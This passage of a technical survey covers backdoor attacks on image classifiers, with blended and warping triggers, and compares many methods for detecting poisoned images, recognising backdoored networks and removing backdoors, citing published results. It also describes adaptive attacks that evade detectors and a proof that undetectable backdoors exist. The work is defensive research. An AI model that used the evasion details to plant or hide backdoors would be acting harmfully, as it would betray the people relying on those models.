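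PSBD relies on the network's response to the trigger withstanding dropout, but it does not depend on where the trigger is or whether the trigger survives brightening. An earlier version, which measured the spread of predictions under dropout, failed on WaNet because predictions for the warped images sometimes varied as much as those for clean images.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-18 networks with 10% of the training images poisoned. Each cell shows the share of poisoned images caught, then the share of clean images flagged by mistake.

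| Dataset and trigger | STRIP | Scale-Up | PSBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blend | 99.3% / 11.8% | 93.9% / 24.4% | 100% / 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 5.0% / 10.1% | 86.9% / 25.1% | 100% / 11.6% |
| GTSRB, blend | 89.7% / 9.3% | 28.6% / 33.7% | 91.0% / 20.7% |
| GTSRB, warp | 3.7% / 10.9% | 12.9% / 30.6% | 99.6% / 11.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, blend | 24.9% / 8.6% | 55.1% / 26.0% | 91.9% / 10.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, warp | 8.7% / 8.2% | 44.6% / 25.4% | 95.9% / 8.6% |

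PSBD is the only one of the three methods that works on both triggers across all the datasets. STRIP detects blended images on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but essentially no warped images on any dataset. On GTSRB, Scale-Up flags clean images more often than triggered ones for both triggers.

Scale-Up detects blended images on CIFAR-10 far better here than in the tests by Pal and colleagues, where it caught 12.7% of them with 18.3% false alarms. Differences in blend opacity and threshold could both contribute to the gap, so neither figure reliably indicates how well Scale-Up detects blending in general.

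PSBD also flags many clean images. When 5,000 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are warped, it flags all 5,000 and about 5,200 clean ones, so the defender discards more clean images than poisoned ones. Some of these clean images probably belong to the target class, because dropout pushes predictions towards a class that they already have. PSBD also caught 98.2% of the poisoned images in an Adap-Blend attack on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%, with 18.4% false alarms.

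Some newer detectors, such as TED++ and the method in *DetectViT* (2026), use values from inside the network instead of altering the incoming image. *DetectViT* uses the attention weights of a vision transformer and compares its method with Scale-Up. It tests several patch triggers and a blended trigger in the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. This setting differs quite a bit from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

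## Can a backdoored model be recognised without its training data?

A defender who has only the trained network has to examine the network itself for a backdoor. Most methods use trigger inversion, which searches for a change to input images that makes the network assign them to a particular class. These methods flag a possible backdoor if the change is unusually small or sends unusually many images to one class.

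### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, is the starting point for most later ones. For a class $c$, the program takes some clean images from other classes and searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that minimise

$$\sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\,c\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

Here $f$ is the network, $L$ is the loss and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the photograph's pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern's. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to class $c$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the sum of the mask values, so it favours small masks.

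Making a clean network label every picture "frog" takes a large change to the pictures, as Nguyen and Tran found for "airplane". If the network has a backdoor that labels any picture with a certain patch "frog", changing only the pixels under the patch is enough. The mask, which marks the pixels to change, should therefore be much smaller for the target class than for the other classes.

The program runs one search per class, so it is slow when there are many classes. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the time at more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

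An outlier test then checks whether any mask is suspiciously small. Suppose the ten searches on a CIFAR-10 network produce masks of size 92, 88, 95, 101, 90, 97, 18, 93, 99 and 85. The median is 92.5, and the distances from it are 0.5, 4.5, 2.5, 8.5, 2.5, 4.5, 74.5, 0.5, 6.5 and 7.5. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 4.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 6.67, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Each mask's index is its distance from the median divided by this estimate. The index is 74.5 / 6.67, or about 11, for the mask of size 18, and no more than 1.3 for the others. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2, so the seventh class is the suspected target.

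This test is far more sensitive with medians than it would be with ordinary averages. The ten sizes have a mean of 85.8 and a standard deviation of 23.1, and most of that spread comes from the one small mask. The small mask is therefore only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, and no value in a set of ten can be more than 3 away.

The test assumes that few classes are targets. If an attacker trains the model to label triggered images from each class as the next class in the list, all ten masks may be small, so none stands out.

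### Does a whole-image trigger have a small mask?

Neural Cleanse should miss both blended and warping triggers. A blended trigger fits the Neural Cleanse formula exactly, with the same mask value at every pixel, but the mask is large. At an opacity of 0.1 on a 32 × 32 image, its size is 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102, compared with 9 for an opaque 3 × 3 patch. It would be the largest mask in the worked example. A warping trigger doesn't fit the formula, because no fixed pattern can move the edges of every photograph.

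Neural Cleanse often finds blended triggers. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on CIFAR-10, using 20 networks per attack for each of three architectures. It flagged 59 of the 60 networks with a blended trigger, 34 of the 60 with a warping trigger and none of the 60 clean ones. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) lists Neural Cleanse's detection rates for blended triggers as 70% on CIFAR-10, 100% on GTSRB, 90% on MNIST and 68% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, with at most 2% false alarms. Most of these figures come from an earlier paper.

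Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) report in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that Neural Cleanse detected a faint chessboard pattern in every CIFAR-10 trial, but also raised false alarms in 28% of trials on clean networks. The pattern changes pixel values across the whole image by 3 steps out of 255.

The likely explanation is that the search doesn't have to reconstruct the whole trigger. Suppose the network adds up evidence for a blended cartoon over all 1,024 pixels, and the 102 most informative pixels supply half the total. At full opacity instead of 0.1, those 102 pixels would supply five times as much evidence as the entire blended trigger, so about 20 of them would be enough, giving a mask of size 20. Real networks don't add evidence this simply, but the example shows how a trigger that covers the whole image can still have a small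 substitute.

The small-mask assumption fails for some blended triggers. Popovic and colleagues report that it did not hold in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition whose 2,000 networks included both patch and blended triggers. Neural Cleanse also depends on the trigger working for every source class. When the trigger worked for only one class, the detection rate for blended triggers fell to between 0% and 33% on the same four datasets, probably because Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that works on images of all classes.

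Detection results are weaker for warping triggers. Neural Cleanse failed to detect Nguyen and Tran's networks when they were trained in noise mode, but Xu and colleagues' 34 detections suggest that many warped networks also learn to respond to some fixed pattern. Yang and colleagues detected the warp and identified the right target class in only 26% of trials on CIFAR-10.

### Searching in feature space

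FeatureRE, the detector that Wang and colleagues built on their hyperplane observation, allows the trigger to be any image transformation and puts the main constraints on the features instead. It splits the network into a first part $A$, up to the last convolutional layer, and a second part $B$, which turns those features into class scores. It then searches for a transformation $F$ and a mask $m$ over the features that minimise

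$$L\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\,c\big).$$

Here $a$ holds the features of a clean image, and $t$ holds the features inside the mask, averaged over images altered by $F$. The formula keeps most of the clean image's features and replaces those inside the mask with the values that the supposed trigger produces. If $B$ then predicts class $c$ for almost any image, those values act as a backdoor.

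To avoid meaningless answers, the search must keep the altered images close to the originals, keep the selected features nearly constant across all the altered images, and limit the mask to at most about 5% of the feature space. The transformation $F$ is a small neural network that turns one image into another, so it can learn to imitate a warp. The program alternates between improving $F$ and $m$, and flags class $c$ if the reconstructed backdoor succeeds more than 80% of the time.

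With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 ResNet-18 networks backdoored with a warping trigger on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean ones. On GTSRB, it detected eight of ten networks with this type of backdoor and flagged none of the ten clean ones. TABOR, which adds constraints to the Neural Cleanse search, detected only three of the 20 backdoored networks on CIFAR-10.

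Wang and colleagues did not test blending, but Xu and colleagues did. In their tests, FeatureRE flagged 48 of 60 networks with blended triggers and 47 of 60 with warping triggers, and wrongly flagged 10 of 60 clean networks. It detected warping better than Neural Cleanse did, but was worse at detecting blending.

An attacker who knows how FeatureRE works can train the network to mix the trigger's features with those of ordinary images. This reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy on patch triggers from 98% to 65%, but it also reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which an owner might notice.

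### Disturbing the neurons

BAN, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, does not reconstruct a trigger. It disturbs the network's weights and checks whether the resulting errors concentrate in one class. If $w$ holds the weights and $b$ the offsets, the program searches for disturbances $\delta$ and $\xi$, up to a fixed size, that maximise the loss on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\xi}\; L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

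With a limit of 0.3, for example, a weight of 0.50 can move anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65. The disturbance spreads a clean network's errors across many classes, but in a backdoored network, one efficient way to cause errors is to strengthen the neurons that carry the backdoor, which sends images without the trigger to the target class.

The result varies with the random starting point, so BAN adds a second step. It learns a mask $m$ over the last features by minimising

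$$L(g \odot m,\, y) - L(g \odot (1-m),\, y) + \lambda\,|m|,$$

where $g$ holds an image's features and $y$ is its true class. The features that the mask keeps should support the right answer, and the remaining ones should lead to a wrong one. BAN then classifies clean images with the disturbed network, using only the remaining features. If most of them end up as "frog", the network probably has a backdoor with that target.

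BTI-DBF, an earlier method, uses the same formula without the last term, and its mask tends to grow until it keeps everything and leaves nothing to examine. It flagged none of the 20 ResNet-18 networks with a blended trigger and seven of the 20 with a warp. After Xu and colleagues added the term, it flagged all 20 with a blended trigger and 18 with a warp.

This table gives the number of networks flagged out of 60 in each column, over the three architectures.

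| Method | Patch | Blend | Warp | Clean (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 46 | 48 | 47 | 10 |
| BTI-DBF, improved | 53 | 55 | 48 | 9 |
| BAN | 59 | 55 | 59 | 0 |

BAN is the only method here that detects more than 90% of the backdoored networks for each of the three triggers, and it raised no false alarms. It needs more clean images than FeatureRE, about 500 on CIFAR-10, but takes 56 seconds for a ResNet-18, compared with 298 for FeatureRE, because it doesn't search each class separately.

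Xu and colleagues attribute the feature-based methods' weaker results on patches and blends to how prominent the backdoor features are. When they learned the mask on a network with a blended trigger, the remaining features still classified clean images well, with a loss of 0.20. On a network with a warping trigger, the loss was 2.34, so the mask had apparently isolated features that mislead the network. This agrees with the larger trigger-activated change that Tajalli and colleagues measured for warping. But the mask for the warping trigger left only about a tenth of the features, and a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30, so part of the difference may reflect how little information was left.

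BAN also flagged all 20 networks in a test of an adaptive attack. The paper calls this attack Adap-Blend in its text but Adap-Patch in its results. Neural Cleanse flagged 18 of the 20, so a search in pixel space can still detect an attack that mixes poisoned and clean images in feature space.

### Suppressing the class's own features

Some classes are easy to imitate even in a clean network. If a few bold strokes make the network label any picture "ship", a trigger search may do better on "ship" than on the real target class. Yang and colleagues therefore use class subspace orthogonalisation, which makes the search avoid the features that normally identify the class being tested.

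The analysis starts with a simple linear classifier, which has one weight vector per class. For each class, the detector looks for the input of length 1 with the highest score. Suppose the weight vector for "ship" has length 5, all of it along ordinary ship features. The vector for the target class "frog" has 3 units along frog features and 2 units along a perpendicular trigger direction, so its length is $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6. The ordinary search gives "ship" the highest score, 5, and misses the backdoor. If the input must be perpendicular to the ordinary features of the class under test, "ship" scores 0, while "frog" still scores 2 because of the trigger.

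In a deep network, the separation is only approximate. The program first learns a mask $v_c$ that selects the features identifying class $c$, using ten clean images per class. It then adds a penalty to the usual search:

$$C_c(z) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \max\big(0,\ \cos(A(z),\, v_c \odot A(x))\big).$$

Here $z$ is the image the search is constructing, $x$ is a clean image of class $c$, $A$ gives an image's features and cos is cosine similarity. The penalty is high when $z$ resembles an ordinary member of the class and zero when it does not.

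Yang and colleagues added this penalty to several detectors, including Neural Cleanse and MMBD. MMBD searches for an input that maximises the lead of one class over all the others, and flags a class if its lead is unusually large. MMBD alone needs no clean images, but adding the penalty requires them.

They trained ten clean networks and ten backdoored ones for each attack and ran each detector five times per network. They also kept the poisoning rate close to the lowest at which each attack worked, which makes detection harder. These results for warping at 5% poisoning show the share of trials in which each method detected the backdoor, followed by its false-alarm rate on clean networks.

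| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 26% / 28% | 72% / 38% | 38% / 90% |
| Neural Cleanse with penalty | 54% / 30% | 78% / 26% | 36% / 72% |
| MMBD | 90% / 14% | 88% / 24% | 100% / 22% |
| MMBD with penalty | 88% / 4% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 12% |

The penalty doubles Neural Cleanse's detection rate on CIFAR-10, but the rate is still poor. MMBD already detected most warped networks, and the penalty mainly reduces its false alarms. When the warp worked for only one source class on CIFAR-10, MMBD detected none of the networks without the penalty and only 20% with it.

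The study's "blend" trigger is a 3 × 3 patch at an opacity of 0.2, so its high detection rates are weak evidence about triggers blended over a whole image. Adap-Blend is a better test, and MMBD with the penalty detected it in 98% of trials on CIFAR-10. The faint chessboard also acts much like a blended trigger. MMBD with the penalty detected it in every CIFAR-10 trial, but in only 48% of trials on each of GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. Neural Cleanse with the penalty detected the chessboard in 100% of trials on GTSRB and 84% on Tiny ImageNet, and no single search was best for both Adap-Blend and the chessboard.

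### Searching over families of triggers

DeBackdoor, a method by Popovic and colleagues, searches separately for each known family of triggers, such as patches, blends, colour filters and warps, whereas FeatureRE allows almost any transformation. DeBackdoor needs only the network's output probabilities and a small set of clean images, with 32 images per step in most tests, so it can examine a model that its owner offers only as an online service.

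The search tries to maximise the attack success rate. That rate changes in jumps, because a slightly better trigger may not yet change the label of any image. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smooth substitute. For each image, let $\Delta$ be the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. The image then counts as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}}$$

of a success. With $\lambda = 10$, improving a trigger so that $\Delta$ rises from −0.3 to −0.2 raises this value from 0.05 to 0.12, although the predicted label stays the same. (The paper's preferred value of $\lambda$, 0.6, must refer to a different scale, because in this formula it would limit the score to 0.65.)

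The program searches for a trigger by simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly tries small changes, keeping every improvement. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger. If the best trigger scores above 95%, the program reports a backdoor.

For blended triggers, DeBackdoor detected 90% of the backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, 98% on GTSRB and 100% on both MNIST and the ImageNet subset, with at most 4% false alarms. When the trigger applied to only one source class, it still detected between 76% and 100%, because it can run the search on images from a single class. Among the competition networks, it perfectly separated those with blended triggers from clean ones.

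For warping, the program searches over control grids of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 points. A 4 × 4 grid requires only 32 numbers, two per point. On CIFAR-10, the best warp found scored an average of 99.9% on backdoored networks and 28.8% on clean ones. The clean average was higher on GTSRB (46.9%) and MNIST (48.1%), but the two groups' scores did not overlap on any of the three datasets.

The search has an advantage here because it uses WaNet's own formula and a range of grid sizes that includes WaNet's default. It would not cover the 224 × 224 grid, with about 100,000 numbers, that Huang and colleagues needed to make WaNet work on larger images. Popovic and colleagues compare their program to antivirus software and acknowledge that it may miss attacks it has no template for. It can still detect some unfamiliar triggers that belong to a known family. The blending search, for example, detected LIRA, an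 attack that generates different noise for each image.

Searching a broader family of triggers also makes it easier to find a "trigger" in a clean network. When DeBackdoor searched for patches of up to 10 × 10 pixels on MNIST, the patches could alter the digit itself, and the AUC fell to 0.9. Nearly all its mistakes about the target class involved the digit 8, which other digits can resemble after a small addition.

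### Reading the weights

A backdoor may also leave traces in the weights that a program can find without running the network. Yu and colleagues' DFBScanner looks for them in the last layer alone. A trigger works only if it overcomes the true class's lead over the target class on the clean image. If that lead is 6 points and the trigger's shift in the features contributes 4, larger weights along the shift or a higher offset for the target class must add more than 2. The gradients drive these changes during training. For example, when the network gives the target class a probability of 10% on a triggered image, the gradient for that class's offset is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so training raises the offset.

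Whether the target class's weights or its offset changes more depends on the network. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, Yu and colleagues found that the target class had the highest offset but no unusual average weight. In a GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, the blended trigger raised the target's weights instead. Yu and colleagues therefore combine several measures of each class's weights and offset, including the shape of the distribution, and compare the result with scores from clean networks.

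Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on more than 5,000 backdoored models from 12 architectures, four datasets and 20 types of trigger. It detected 97.17% of them, with 0.95% false alarms, and took about a millisecond per model without a graphics processor. These are overall rates, so results could be weaker for a particular trigger. Yu and colleagues also chose their measures by how well those measures detected backdoors in various settings, so the rates may be lower for attacks unlike those in the benchmark.

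Speed matters most to a website that hosts many models, where even a false alarm rate below 1% is significant. If 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, DFBScanner should find about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 95 clean ones. A slower method could then check the hundred or so flagged models.

The weight-based test that Karayalçin and colleagues tried on vision transformers is similarly fast and finds warping, but it misses some visible patches.

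### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An owner who regularly updates a model has an earlier version known to be clean, which someone who downloads a model lacks. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a method that compares the updated model with this earlier version. MIST needs the original clean training data and a few clean images from the update. The only data it doesn't need is the poisoned data, so it solves an easier problem than the other detectors do.

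MIST summarises a network by histograms called spectra. The program makes each spectrum from all test images that the network assigns to one class, by collecting the last convolutional layer's values before the non-linear function, rescaling them and binning them. A spectrum is more stable than the values of individual neurons, which can differ greatly between two training runs on the same data.

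The program first estimates how much a harmless update changes the spectra. It splits the clean data in half, trains a network on one half, updates it with the other and measures the distance between the old and new spectra for each class. Pasini and colleagues repeat this 15 times. When a real update arrives, the program measures the same distances and scores how unusual they are compared with those from the harmless updates, allowing for correlations between classes. With ten classes, it flags the update if the score exceeds about 29.6. If the distances are normally distributed, only one in a thousand harmless updates should exceed this limit.

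Pasini and colleagues first measured how well the distances alone separate backdoored updates from clean ones. The AUC for each dataset was as follows.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Warp | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Both triggers therefore change the network's response to clean images enough to distinguish a backdoored update from an ordinary one. The warp on CelebA is the main exception. Pasini and colleagues attribute the generally lower results on that dataset to the variety of its photographs, which makes both the ordinary task and the backdoor harder to learn.

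Across all eight attacks, the complete MIST method classified 98% of the models correctly on CIFAR-10, 95% on SVHN, 100% on GTSRB and 86% on CelebA. It averaged 95%, compared with 75% for FeatureRE and 64% for Neural Cleanse, neither of which uses an earlier version of the model. MIST's average fell to 89% when there was an additional clean update between the trusted version and the one being tested, so the trusted version needs to be updated as the model changes.

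### Detectors trained on other models

A defender can train many clean and backdoored networks and have another program learn to tell them apart, rather than choosing a test by hand. Universal litmus patterns does this by learning a set of artificial images on which a network's outputs reveal a backdoor. Another method, MNTD, trains a classifier on the responses of many example networks.

These detectors can work very well when the suspect model resembles their training examples. The best entry in the Trojan Detection Challenge trained a classifier on the weights of 1,000 clean and backdoored networks from the competition's training set. But the organisers had produced the training and test networks for the same task, so the result does not show how the classifier would respond to an unfamiliar trigger.

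Wang and colleagues' tests on warping are less encouraging for learned detectors. Litmus patterns found one of 20 warped networks, while FeatureRE found 17 of the same 20. In a separate test with a smaller architecture, an MNTD-style classifier found 16 of 20 but also flagged 4 of 20 clean networks, while FeatureRE found 18 and flagged none of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned detectors' dependence on their example networks. Popovic and colleagues similarly attribute MNTD's weaker performance in the competition to artificial examples that did not match the real backdoored models closely enough.

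None of these experiments isolates the effect of an unfamiliar trigger. A direct test would be to train the detector on, for example, patches and blends, then test it on warps with the same dataset and architecture. Until a learned detector passes such a test, a "clean" result mainly rules out backdoors similar to those in its training examples.

### A theoretical limit

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's outputs can detect, provided that secure digital signatures exist. For certain simple models built on random features, and under a further assumption that a mathematical problem is hard, even an efficient test that reads all the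 weights fails. These backdoors use special cryptographic constructions, so the proofs do not imply that a network that learned a blended or warping trigger from poisoned images is equally hard to recognise.

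## Can a backdoor be removed?

An owner who finds a backdoor in a network can train a replacement, but only with clean data and enough computing time. Many defences are designed to repair the existing network instead, usually with a few thousand clean images. Others change the training procedure so that a network can learn from poisoned data without learning the trigger.

A repair can stop the attack without erasing the trigger's effect. It only has to shrink the shift the trigger causes in the features, or make the target class's score less sensitive to that shift, until the target class no longer scores higher than the source class.

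### Pruning

Pruning switches off parts of the network, usually whole channels. It relies on the backdoor using its own channels, like the neurons that Gu and colleagues found were active only when the sticker was present. Dunnett and colleagues divide most pruning methods into those that rank channels by a fixed measure and those that learn a mask over the channels.

Fine-pruning ranks channels by their activity on clean images. The defender switches off the least active channels until accuracy on clean images drops by a set amount, then briefly trains the network on clean images to recover some of the lost accuracy. This should work if the trigger's channels are mostly inactive on ordinary images, which is more likely for a corner patch than for a whole-image trigger. Channels that detect a cartoon's outlines may also respond to the outlines of animals, and channels that detect a warp respond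 to edges, which every photograph contains. These channels can survive pruning because they are active on clean images.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for sensitive neurons instead of quiet ones. It gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_m\; \alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

$w$ denotes the weights, $b$ the offsets, and $L$ the loss on clean images. The inner search finds the small disturbances $\delta$ and $\xi$ that cause the most errors, much as BAN does to detect a backdoor. The outer search lowers the mask values of neurons that make these errors possible. With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.2, the loss under disturbance counts four times as much as the ordinary loss. The program then removes every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold.

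A neuron that detects the trigger is a likely candidate for removal by adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), because amplifying it slightly can make the model classify clean images as the target class. ANP should work well against warping triggers, since they caused a much larger trigger-activated change than blending triggers in tests by Tajalli and colleagues.

The threshold determines how much accuracy the model loses. Wu, Chen and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, using 5% of the training set (2,500 images) as clean data. One of their triggers was SIG, which, like a blend, adds the same pattern to the whole image, in this case faint stripes.

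| Pruning threshold | Attack success | Benign accuracy | Striped images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| no pruning | 97.2% | 84.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 9.6% | 83.8% | 65.9% |
| 0.3 | 7.0% | 82.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.4 | 7.6% | 82.9% | 66.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 81.8% | 65.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 80.5% | 64.7% |

The lowest threshold cuts the attack's success rate by almost 88 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 0.7 points. Reducing the success rate further, from 9.6% to 1.0%, lowers accuracy by another 3.4 points. Removing the last few points of attack success can reduce accuracy much more. With one of the patch triggers, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the success rate from 1.2% to 0.1% and benign accuracy from 85.4% to 70.3%.

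The last column shows that about a third of the striped images still receive a wrong label, although few of them receive the attacker's. The stripes probably cause some of these errors by obscuring the picture.

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), the method that Zheng and colleagues designed, needs no images at all. It estimates how strongly each channel can amplify a small change in its input. For channel $k$, the estimate is

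$$\lambda_k = \frac{|\gamma_k|}{\sigma_k}\,\lVert W_k\rVert_2.$$

The matrix $W_k$ holds the channel's filter weights, with one row per input channel. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The fraction comes from batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel's output by dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and multiplying by a learned number $\gamma_k$. CLP removes a channel if

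$$\lambda_k > \bar\lambda + u\,s,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates in that layer, and $u$ is typically 3. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, CLP removes every channel above 3.5.

The idea suits faint triggers, because a network must amplify a faint trigger for it to determine the output. However, Tajalli and colleagues found that the highest value of this kind of estimate was hardly larger in a network backdoored with either trigger than in a clean one. If the backdoor's channels barely stand out, CLP must either leave them in place or remove useful channels too.

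### Retraining on clean images

Plain fine-tuning continues training on clean, correctly labelled images. It can leave a backdoor in place because a weight's gradient is proportional to the activation of the neuron that feeds it. If a neuron is inactive on every clean image, fine-tuning barely changes its outgoing weights, and the trigger can still activate it afterwards.

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) fine-tuned a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attack had poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image–text pairs (0.3%). Fine-tuning on clean pairs reduced the blended trigger's success rate by only about half, from 97.7% to 49.8%.

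Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses fine-tuning twice. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network to serve as a teacher, then fine-tunes the original network, the student, to match both the correct labels and the teacher's attention maps. An attention map adds up the squared activations of all channels at each position:

$$A(p) = \sum_k F_k(p)^2.$$

If two channels have values of 1 and 3 at some position, the attention there is 1² + 3² = 10. The student's loss includes the distance between its attention maps and the teacher's, after each map is scaled to length 1. Matching the maps should help most against a patch, which draws attention to one spot, whereas a blend or a warp affects the whole image. The defender computes the maps on clean images, so the loss never directly measures how the trigger changes the student's attention.

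I-BAU has a two-level objective that does include a stand-in for the trigger:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner search finds the one small change $\delta$ that causes the most errors when added to all $n$ clean images. The outer search adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network still gives each image its true class $y_i$. The best $\delta$ depends on the weights, and I-BAU accounts for this when computing the gradient for the outer search. A single $\delta$ can imitate a blended trigger, but not a warp, whose effect on the pixels differs from image to image.

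Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM) disturbs the weights instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\xi).$$

Plain fine-tuning often has little to correct, because a backdoored network already classifies clean images well. At each step, FT-SAM temporarily moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The temporary move creates errors, and correcting them takes the weights further from where they started than plain fine-tuning does. FT-SAM also allows larger temporary moves for larger weights, which tends to shrink the large weights that backdoors often rely on.

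Zhu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training images poisoned and 2,500 clean images to repair the network. They also tested SAU, which trains the network on images designed to mislead it, and FST, which resets the last layer before fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Repair | Blend | Warp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| NAD | 47.6% | 0.7% |
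| I-BAU | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| FT-SAM | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| SAU | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| FST | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Every method nearly eliminated the warp's effect, but the blend was much harder to remove. For I-BAU, this is the opposite of what its formula suggests. One possible explanation is that edges in clean photographs partly activate the channels that detect the warp, so retraining changes those channels. Retraining may change the channels that detect the blended cartoon less, because no clean photograph contains it.

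These figures do not include benign accuracy. In a related test, apparently on the networks with the blended trigger, Zhu and colleagues added very slight noise to each image. Benign accuracy was 92.1% after FT-SAM, 91.3% after SAU and 88.9% after I-BAU.

Huang and colleagues found blending easier to remove than warping with NAD. At a poisoning rate of 5%, also with 2,500 clean images, the attack success rate fell to 1.5% for blending and 9.5% for warping. Their blend had an opacity of 0.1, half the BackdoorBench default that Zhu and colleagues used. They tuned NAD separately for each attack and reported the best result, which a defender without the trigger cannot do.

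Neural Cleanse can also repair a network using the trigger it reconstructs. Huang and colleagues trained the network to give the correct labels to images with that trigger. The blended trigger's success rate fell from 98.3% to 5.7%, and benign accuracy dropped by about one point, but the warping trigger still succeeded 98.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found no improvement with either trigger. Wu and colleagues attribute such all-or-nothing results to the detection step, which gives different answers from one run to the next. The repair starts only if that step finds the backdoor.

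### Training safely on poisoned data

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) exploits the speed at which a network learns a trigger. During the first epochs, the loss on poisoned images usually falls faster than the loss on clean ones. The defender trains for a while, isolates the 1% of training images with the lowest loss, continues training on the rest, and finally makes the network unlearn the isolated images by minimising

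$$L(\text{remaining images}) - L(\text{isolated images}).$$

Because of the minus sign, the network improves its score by misclassifying the isolated images. During the early phase, a setting called the flooding level keeps the loss on most images from falling too low, so the easily learned poisoned images stand out.

The defender needs no clean images, but most of the isolated images must be poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the defender isolates 500 images. If the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the data, only 50 images carry the trigger, so at least 450 of the isolated images are clean. Wu and colleagues found that isolation was very unreliable at low poisoning rates and that results varied widely between random seeds.

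ABL should isolate images with a clearly visible blended trigger well, because the network can learn that trigger easily. Images poisoned by warping with noise mode are harder to isolate. The network has to distinguish the exact warp from disturbed versions with other labels, so the loss on the poisoned images may not fall early.

ABL can also damage the classifier. With the striped trigger from the pruning table, it reduced the attack's success from 97.2% to zero at all five flooding levels, but benign accuracy fell from 84.5% to between 53.7% and 74.1%. With the weakest patch, the two highest flooding levels made the network assign almost every image to the target class.

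Decoupled training, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, prevents the network from connecting the trigger with the target label while it learns its features. It has three stages:

1. The network learns features without labels. The program makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar features and other images different ones.
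2. The program freezes the features and trains only the last layers, using all the labels. It then ranks the images by loss and keeps the labels of the half with the lowest loss.
3. The whole network trains again on all the images, with labels only for the trusted half.

In the first stage, an image of a dog with a cartoon blended into it should end up near other dog images, because the random alterations damage the cartoon and no label trains the network to detect it. In the second stage, the false label "frog" produces a high loss, and the program discards that label. A warped dog image should lie even closer to other dog images, since the warp adds no new content.

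Huang and colleagues tested each stage's contribution on CIFAR-10. When they learned the features in the ordinary way and kept the other stages, the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time with the blend and 98.4% with the warp. Learning the features without labels and then training the last layers in the ordinary way reduced these rates to 12.2% and 9.5%. A loss function designed for noisy labels lowered them further, to 6.2% and 7.1%, but accuracy on clean images was only 82.3% and 81.2%. The last stage raised this accuracy to 92.2% and 91.2%.

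This table shows the attack success rate, followed by benign accuracy, at a poisoning rate of 5%. NAD used a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, while decoupled training used no verified clean images.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, blend | CIFAR-10, warp | ImageNet subset, blend | ImageNet subset, warp |
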